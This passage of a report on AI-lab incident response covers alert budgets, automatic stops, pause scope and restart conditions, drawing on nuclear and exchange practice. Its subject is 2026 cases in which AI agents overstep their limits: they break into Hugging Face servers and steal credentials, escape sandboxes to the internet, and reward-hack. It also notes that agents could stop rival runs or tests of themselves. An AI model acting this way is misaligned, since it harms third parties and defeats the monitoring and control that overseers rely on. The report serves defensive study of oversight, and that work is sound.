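They applied this method to a distillation column in the design for a plant making para-xylene, a raw material for plastics, then checked the results with a simulation. In one scenario, a cooling valve closes and the gas leaving a compressor heats up from its normal 62°C. The alarm sounds at 80°C, and the compressor's limit is 120°C. Industry guidance recommends giving an operator at least 20 to 30 minutes to detect the problem, understand it, decide what to do and act. To leave 20 minutes, the temperature could rise by no more than 2°C a minute, but it rose faster. The time available was also far too short when pressure built up in the column and when the liquid at its base drained away. Akintoye and Harrow concluded that an alarm could not count as protection in any of the three cases.

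Setting the alarm at 70°C instead of 80°C would give the operator a quarter more time if the temperature rose steadily, but the alarm would also sound more often for harmless changes. PTQ's *Revamps 2025 Issue* (2025) divides process safety time into the period before the safety system's trigger and the period after it. Only the second period is available for a response. A laboratory that measures time to harm from the appearance of a score must likewise subtract the time it takes to notice the score.

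Nuclear regulators apply a simpler rule. In Britain, *Early initiation of safety systems* (2024), the Office for Nuclear Regulation's guidance for inspectors, says that safety systems should start automatically for faults that develop in less than about 30 minutes. The plant's safety should not depend on anything an operator does in the first 30 minutes after the control room learns of the fault. European regulators use the same figure but count from when the fault occurs. The International Atomic Energy Agency suggests 30 minutes for actions in the control room and 60 for those elsewhere in the plant.

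ONR's reason for the 30 minutes is that people are most likely to make mistakes immediately after an emergency begins, when they are under stress and facing many alarms they don't yet understand. Designers must therefore build systems that need no operator action during that period, for example with enough cooling water that nobody has to start a pump. The figure does not come from measuring how long operators need, so if analysis shows that they will need 45 minutes to understand a fault, the designer has to allow 45.

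ONR accepts a shorter time for some jobs. A crane driver who hears an alarm is already watching the load, and the right response is always to stop the crane. An AI researcher watching one run with a stop button within reach is in a similar position. An engineer woken at 2:20 to judge an unfamiliar score is more like the control-room operator. The 35 minutes in the overnight budget is close to the nuclear figure.

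American regulators had taken up the question by 1978. NRC's *Item B-17* says that existing nuclear plants still relied on operators to respond to some disturbances at that time. ANSI/ANS's *Time Response Design Criteria for Nuclear Safety Related Operator Actions* (1984) set criteria for deciding which actions a person could take and which had to be automated.

Financial exchanges can tolerate much less delay. In the flash crash of May 6, 2010, a widely traded future on the S&P 500 share index fell 5% within four and a half minutes, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. At 2:45:28 p.m. the exchange's software paused trading in the contract for five seconds. Selling pressure eased and prices steadied. CME Group (2010), which runs the exchange, said the pause gave traders time to enter and change orders and credited it with the recovery that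 followed, though the company was praising its own system. No committee could have met in time to order such a pause.

Five weeks later, regulators adopted automatic pauses for individual stocks. *Stock Market Circuit Breakers* describes the current version, in which exchanges set a band around a stock's average price over the previous five minutes. If the price reaches the edge of the band and does not move back within 15 seconds, trading in the stock pauses for five minutes. Trading across the whole market stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% or 13% from the previous day's close, unless the fall happens after 3:25 p.m. A fall of 20% ends trading for the day. The broker TD Ameritrade lists four days in March 2020 when such halts took effect.

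Designers of plants, reactors and exchanges compare the time available with the time people need, and let a machine act first when people would be too slow. Laboratories can copy this rule more easily than the figures used in those industries, because nobody has a formula for how long a model with a new ability will take to misuse it, as an engineer has for how fast a compressor heats up.

### The Hugging Face intrusion as a test of the budget

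OpenAI's timeline of the Hugging Face intrusion is the best public evidence on how fast agents do damage. It covers unauthorised actions rather than unexpected capability results, but a model with a newly discovered hacking ability could cause damage in the same way.

Agents reached the internet shortly after midnight UTC on July 8 and first extracted secrets from Hugging Face's servers more than three days later, at 4:38 a.m. on July 11. The decisive steps took only 29 minutes. An agent uploaded a malicious file at 4:35, the server returned its secrets three minutes later, and by 5:04 the stolen credentials were on the agents' message board.

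OpenAI's 30-minute target for sending an alert and its 30-minute rule for clearing one add up to an hour, so an alert triggered by the upload would probably have come too late. One triggered by the first internet access would have left days to respond. OpenAI thinks its newer monitoring would have paged someone more than a day before the breach, which would have left at least 23 hours to spare. Laboratories that want people to make the decision should look for the slow early steps of an attack, because the later ones may happen too fast for anything but software to interrupt.

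More time helps only if people use it. The warnings in May and June came weeks before the intrusion. On June 27, the budget failed at the decision step, after every earlier step had succeeded.

On July 19 the budget failed in a different way, because responders took five and a half hours to begin the shutdown. Agents had read the company's stored secrets two hours and 40 minutes after the alert, and had gained full control of an underlying machine after nearly four hours. One agent solved the hacking exercise it was given three minutes before the shutdown began. To protect the secrets, responders would have had to begin the shutdown in less than half the time.

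An automatic stop might have saved most of that time, but the software would have needed a way to identify which run to stop. The alert concerned unusual requests from accounts attached to the package server, and OpenAI connected it to the hacking test only later. The company is now building tools that can find and halt evaluations by the type of agent, task or computing job. Without a way to trace alerts to runs, software could act quickly only by stopping everything on the affected system.

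### Sorting results by how long they can wait

A laboratory can sort unexpected results by comparing the shortest plausible time to harm with the time a response would take. If a response takes 71 minutes when the first person misses the page, two hours is a sensible allowance for any response that depends on paging.

| Handling | When it fits | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Discuss at the next morning meeting | Harm is very unlikely before the meeting | A small model with no tools beats its forecast on a mathematics test, and no larger run will use the recipe before then |
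| Page someone | Harm could come before the meeting, but not within two hours | A large model's hacking score jumps six hours before it is due to receive new tools |
| Stop automatically, then page | Harm could come within two hours | An agent in a sandbox connects to an outside server |

The day of the week affects the first category. A result that appears at 6 p.m. on a Tuesday will wait 15 hours for a 9 a.m. meeting, but one that appears at the same time on a Friday will wait 63. For some results that could wait on a Tuesday, the laboratory must therefore page someone on a Friday, unless it stops agents from building on them over the weekend.

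The overnight score doesn't fit neatly into one row. Nobody could know at 2:00 that a break-in would come at 5:00. The earliest foreseeable danger was at 3:00, when a larger model would start its hacking tests, and an hour is too short to rely on paging someone. The small automatic stop described in the previous section would hold the larger models' hacking tests, and the smaller runs could then probably continue until morning.

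The hold lengthens the time to harm, as the extra cooling water does for a reactor, and this is often easier than getting people to respond faster. If the two larger runs wait from 3:00 until a meeting at 9:00 and no other job can use their processors, the delay costs $18,000. The laboratory can decide whether to spend that or wake an engineer. It can also lengthen the time to harm by giving new models internet access only during working hours and by running the riskiest tests when the relevant experts are awake.

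Sorting results by time to harm can be unreliable when the ability is new. People base their estimates of that time on what earlier models could do, and an unexpected result is evidence that those estimates are out of date. It is safer to ask what the model could reach if it were much more capable than its score suggests. A model with no tools, network connection or larger successor in progress has few ways to do harm overnight, whatever its ability.

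### Who controls an automatic stop

Researchers may object that automatic stops hand control of their work to software, or to whoever can trigger it. Unnecessary stops can also be expensive. PTQ describes how engineers added a time delay to a steam plant's safety system to avoid needless shutdowns, which could have seriously disrupted the refinery it served. Suppose a laboratory's automatic rules wrongly stop one run in 10,000, and agents launch 100,000 runs a week. If each of the ten false stops idles processors that cost $1,500 an hour for seven hours, the total is $105,000 a week, or about $5.5 million a year. That cost is tolerable if the rules prevent one loss of that size each year, and most stopped runs would be much smaller, which would lower the total. But a rule that wrongly stopped one run in 100 would cost a hundred times as much, and staff would soon find ways around it.

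Stopping one part of a system can also make things worse elsewhere. During the flash crash, the New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in some shares while other exchanges carried on. Euromoney's *FX comment* reports that regulators suspected that this mismatch worsened the crash. Agents that lose access to one server may similarly move their work to another, as OpenAI's agents did in July, so an automatic stop has to cover the routes those agents could use.

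The harm from misuse of the power to stop runs is harder to estimate. Chan and colleagues warn that automation could leave decisions about dangerous capabilities to a handful of people with few checks on them. Whoever sets the triggers for stopping a run could become one of those people. A manager could narrow the forecast range for a project they disliked until ordinary results stopped it, or widen the range for one they favoured until no result would. If any agent could stop any run, an agent could also halt competing runs to get more processors, or halt a test of itself.

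These are good reasons to restrict automatic stops, but not for relying on people who would arrive too late. Software that can stop a run doesn't need the power to delete it, change it or choose the next experiment. It could act only on facts that a program can establish, such as a connection to an outside address, and on deadlines that people set in advance, such as the 3:00 hold. The risk owner would still decide whether a new ability is dangerous enough to justify weeks of delay. Agents could be allowed to stop their own runs but required to page a person about any others.

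Staff at British nuclear plants can start a safety system early, but the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) expects the design to prevent them from switching it off while it is responding correctly to a fault. That makes sense where engineers understand the faults well and a shutdown is nearly always safe. An AI lab's alarms are much less reliable, so people need a way to overrule them, but the affected team should not be able to do so alone.

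Automatic systems also fail. At the Buncefield oil depot in England, a faulty gauge kept the high-level alarm from reaching the operator as a tank filled. Akintoye and Harrow recount that the independent switch meant to stop the flow also failed, and the tank overflowed and exploded. A laboratory should regularly test its automatic stops on harmless runs, and keep people on call even for dangers that software is supposed to catch. It should also guard the triggers against unnoticed changes. Raising a limit on hacking scores from 30% to 70% could disable the stop as effectively as switching it off, so the change should require approval from someone outside the project and leave a record that the project's staff and agents can't edit.

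## What a pause covers and how work restarts

In the overnight example, the run that scored 61% had finished by the time its score appeared, so stopping it would achieve nothing. The danger came from what agents did with the result. Whoever orders a pause therefore has to say which work it covers, and the laboratory has to know which other work used the result.

### Choosing the scope

| Scope | What stops in the overnight example | When it fits |
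|---|---|---|
| One run | A single follow-up run on a larger model | Only that run's settings are at fault |
| One kind of evaluation | The hacking test, for every model | The test or its sandbox is faulty |
| One model | All use of the model that scored 61% | The model is dangerous wherever it runs |
| A model and its derivatives | That model, and every model trained from its weights, recipe or output | Other models could acquire the same ability |
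| All training of a kind | Every reinforcement learning run in which models use tools | The fault is in equipment or methods that these runs share |

How much to pause depends on the cause of the problem. For example, OpenAI had given an agent in a training run a stored copy of the web to search. On September 20, 2026, the agent found a gap in the filter on the domain name system, which translates website names into network addresses, and reached a public chatbot. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reports that OpenAI stopped that run and later paused all other training, evaluation and tool use by its most capable models. If other runs relied on the same filter, stopping only that run left the rest exposed. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) adds that a kill switch failed, which is another reason to look beyond a single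 run.

An engineer woken at 2:20 a.m. won't know the cause, so starting with a wide, short pause and narrowing it as check results come in is usually safer. If an older model's score on the hacking test also jumps, for example, the engineer can release the follow-up runs and keep only the test switched off.

### Tracing what used a result

A laboratory can quickly find the work that depends on a result only if its software recorded, when each run began, what that run drew on. Each record should name the run's starting checkpoint, recipe and training data, and the results the agent had read before proposing the run. A program can then start from the run that scored 61% and list every run that used it, then every run that used those, until it finds no more.

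By 3:30 a.m., agents had started 40 follow-up runs with the same recipe, and a search for the recipe's name would find them all. If another team's agents had also started eight runs that train different models on solutions written by the 61% model, the search would miss those eight, although their models might learn the same hacking techniques.

If the ability is real, it can spread through weights, recipes and training data, so the laboratory should consider pausing all 48 runs. If the score came from a bug, the runs are no more dangerous than any others, but agents chose the recipe because of that score. Some agents may also have dropped a better recipe after reading the summary. To find those decisions, the laboratory needs to know what each agent had read.

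The software that launches runs should write these records, because an agent might leave something out. If just 5% of connections are missing, a program will find a run three steps away only about 86% of the time.

OpenAI's response to the Hugging Face intrusion shows how hard it can be to find everything a pause should cover. By July 23, staff reported that they had shut down all work involving the family of research models behind most of the attack. On July 25, OpenAI stopped training and running the main model and those derived from it. On July 29, it found and shut down one more checkpoint from the family. That checkpoint had been receiving little traffic, so a search for busy models could easily have missed it.

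Tracing a model's descendants isn't always enough. On July 19, agents running on a different model found signing keys and code that earlier agents had left in the package server's storage, and used them to regain administrator access. A laboratory should also record which shared storage each run can read or write, and clean that storage before restarting anything.

### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic between them stopped work at nearly every scope in the first table:

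| Pause | Trigger | Scope | Length | Condition for restarting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, February | Signs of reward hacking | One training run | Three days of training discarded | Changes to the training environments |
| Anthropic, April | Faulty environments arriving faster than staff could vet them | All changes to production environments | About a month | Repair and recertification |
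| OpenAI, from July 20 | Agents had compromised its infrastructure | The ExploitGym test, and all code execution in training | Different for each job | Stronger isolation and case-by-case review |
| OpenAI, by July 25 | The Hugging Face intrusion | A model family and its derivatives | No end date announced | Case-by-case review |
| OpenAI, summer | The same intrusion | Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release | Two weeks | Tougher environments and wider monitoring |
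| Anthropic, summer | Claude's break-ins during hacking tests | Higher-risk training environments for unreleased models | Several weeks, longer for some | A new classifier, and human review for some |
| OpenAI, from August 7 | Astra's possible "critical" hacking ability | Astra work below a new security standard | Many jobs still paused on August 18 | Moving each job to a more secure environment |
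| OpenAI, from September | An agent's access to the live internet | Training, evaluation and tool use by the most capable models | About four weeks | A verified repair and more attempts to break the system |

Only the Astra restriction began mainly with test results. The other pauses followed agents' actions or faulty environments, so they are indirect evidence of how a laboratory would handle a surprising score. OpenAI announced the two-week pause after the Astra finding, but its account of computing use suggests the pause came earlier, between July 20 and August 6.

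A pause leaves the model unchanged, whereas Anthropic's February rollback removed what the model had learned during the discarded days. The April freeze addressed more than the faulty environments. The company had also found that some runs had accidentally trained on models' written reasoning, which could teach a model to hide its real reasons.

### What restarting required

After the July shutdown, OpenAI restored a limited, more secure way to run code, then decided separately whether each job could resume. It required stronger sandboxes and network controls designed so that a single breach could not open a path to the internet. Anthropic moved its riskiest hacking tests into stronger sandboxes. It also asked outside testers to confirm that every task was solvable and to have the model try to escape, under close supervision, before each set of tests.

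The April freeze shows how to resume using a large collection of similar items. Anthropic wrote a common specification for rewards and environments, rebuilt its review process, and required each repaired environment to pass review before it could enter another training run. A laboratory could likewise release each recipe from a suspect batch when it passes review, rather than restarting the whole batch at once.

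OpenAI set a different condition for its largest planned reinforcement learning run, which was still on hold in mid-August. Before starting it, the company wanted to use smaller runs to study the models' behaviour, test its safeguards and gather evidence of alignment.

Small trials use little compute, but they can't rule out rare behaviour. If a model attempts 1,000 tasks without trying to escape, the true rate of escape attempts could still be as high as 0.3%, with 95% confidence. At that rate, a run of a million tasks would include about 3,000 escape attempts. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below one in a million takes about three million trials without an escape attempt.

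The behaviour may also change with scale. OpenAI found that agents with larger reasoning budgets were more likely to join the message board, and that unauthorised probing increased during training in one of the runs behind its research model. A short trial could end before either problem appeared. The large run therefore also needs isolation strong enough to contain an attempt that nobody predicted from the trials.

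The September incident suggests that the summer's conditions were too weak. OpenAI had used the two-week pause to strengthen its research environments and test them for flaws by attacking them, but an agent reached the internet the following month. The earlier tests either missed the gap or didn't cover that setup.

Before the next restart, OpenAI also used its strongest models to attack the system, according to its *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on October 23. The models found ways to escape hardened virtual machines, reach the internet and communicate between supposedly isolated tasks. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI恢复最强AI模型训练 切断互联网访问以防意外* (2026), a Chinese report on the restart, nearly all the services that OpenAI had left connected for logging, measurement and authentication had flaws that gave agents limited internet access. OpenAI patched the flaws, tightened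 its network and decided to keep frontier training disconnected from the internet until it considers its safeguards sufficient.

KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reports that OpenAI had resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its most advanced models. The Chinese report doesn't mention the largest run, so OpenAI may have started it, redesigned it or dropped it.

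### Who decided that the conditions were met

In each case, the company that wanted to resume judged its own safeguards. OpenAI's internal safety group and a board committee reviewed its response to the Hugging Face intrusion, but OpenAI does not say who approved each restart. Anthropic does not name the people who recertified its environments. It planned an independent review by METR, but it had already resumed most of its reinforcement learning when it announced the plan.

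Vague conditions make this arrangement weaker. Condon (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that OpenAI promised in September to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", but an outsider can't check whether OpenAI is confident. The condition in OpenAI's incident report, a verified repair and further attacks to test the system, is more specific and easier to check, though it doesn't specify how much testing would be enough.

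A *safety case*, a structured argument with evidence that a system is acceptably safe, can make the conditions for restarting more precise. OpenAI said its safety case for the September run had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect it if it did. The agent's access proved the first assumption false, so making it true again became an obvious condition for restarting. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI calls full safety cases an aspiration, because new abilities make AI harder to analyse than an aircraft or a reactor.

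Anthropic used fixed conditions for a different purpose that spring, when it moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Each team had to meet strict exit criteria before returning to its old job, and most had done so by early summer. On the first day of a pause, a laboratory could similarly write down its conditions for restarting, before delays give anyone a reason to relax them. The risk owner can add conditions if the checks reveal a new danger, but removing one should require the agreement of someone outside the project.

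### What a pause leaves running

When OpenAI restricted Astra in August, researchers soon found other uses for its processors. In the following week, OpenAI allocated 59.2% less computing to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models and 17.2% more to other models. The increase offset about 85% of the decrease. It follows that Astra-class models had been using about a quarter of the total, and that the total fell by about 2%.

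Reassigning capacity makes pauses cheaper. If 85% of it went to equally useful work, holding the six overnight follow-up runs for a week would cost about $230,000 instead of $1.5 million. Researchers would probably get somewhat less value from their second choice of work. But reassigning capacity also means that pausing one model may barely slow a company's research, and the replacement experiments can produce unexpected results too.

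Knowledge also survives a pause. OpenAI moved the research model's weights into restricted storage, removed other copies and began changing the encryption keys. That makes the model harder to use, but the people and agents who worked on it may still know how to build another. In the overnight example, anyone who read the summary could reproduce the recipe in one small run. The laboratory should therefore restrict access to the recipe as well as the weights, and have its launch software reject new runs that closely match the recipe.

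A pause can also stop the work needed to end it. Researchers have to run a model to measure its tendency to escape or to test a monitor on it. OpenAI therefore moved safety and alignment work to its new secure environments first. Between July 20 and August 6, most of the computing for Astra-class reinforcement learning went to runs meant to test safety and security improvements. In August, Forkast quoted Mia Glaese, who leads safety and alignment at OpenAI, as saying the company was still "very far from everything running back to normal".

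Exempting safety research from a pause creates a loophole if teams can relabel ordinary experiments. A laboratory could require teams to name the safeguard each exempt run tests and the restart condition it will help settle. Exempt runs should use the same isolation as any other run of the same model, because an agent can escape from a safety experiment too.

Agents can also keep proposing experiments while the processors are unavailable. At the overnight rate of about 29 launches an hour, a 12-hour pause would leave roughly 350 runs waiting. Starting them all at once could overwhelm the reviewers who had just cleared the original alert. The laboratory should discard runs that relied on a result it has since rejected and release the rest in batches.

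### The dispute over pausing alone

A leading company that pauses for two weeks loses little of its position, but a year's pause could leave it far behind. Anthropic argues that stopping alone could make the world less safe, because total risk depends on all developers of powerful models. If one developer stops to add protections while others continue, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the one that stopped would lose its ability to do safety research and advance the public benefit.

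Anthropic's policy commits it to delaying development in only two situations, both involving models that cross its threshold for automated research. If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay as needed until it can strongly argue that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk, it will delay until its own protections are at least as good. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider pausing" in other cases. If a decision to continue relies heavily on the risks that competitors already pose, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must explicitly approve the supporting risk report.

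Neither promise covers the case that most worries critics, a close race in which nobody has shown that the risk is contained. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September, said of Anthropic and OpenAI, "Neither company is acting responsibly." Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, agreed with Coxon about the danger but believed the company was trying its best. OpenAI's Pachocki wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer.

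The problem with Anthropic's argument is that every developer can use it. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the situation to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by not cooperating, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if both cooperated. Governments can reason the same way. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said America couldn't pause "because the Chinese won't pause".

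The argument is much weaker when the immediate danger comes from a company's own experiments. OpenAI's agents would have done Hugging Face the same damage no matter how careful Anthropic or a Chinese laboratory had been. The 2026 pauses also suggest that a leading company can stop briefly and still influence the field, since OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra about four weeks after restricting work on it. They are little evidence of whether a company could stop for a year and still do so.

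On July 28, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026) reports that they urged the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They wanted the means to slow down if necessary, and did not ask for an immediate halt. On June 4, Anthropic had called for a globally coordinated pause mechanism.

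The letter's signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as well as Kaplan, Clark and Pachocki. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter within hours, and that some people in the industry credited it with the summer's pauses. The letter can't have prompted OpenAI's first shutdown, which came eight days before it. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a nonprofit on AI standards, welcomed the pauses but told Nolan that the field needed "predictable, verifiable pacing", not "ad hoc decisions to slow down".

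To verify an agreement to slow frontier development, inspectors would need figures for all of a company's training and records that link new models to the ones it had agreed to stop. The company's word that it had paused a named model would not be enough. An inspector who saw only Astra's computing in August would have reported a 59% fall, while the total fell by about 2%.
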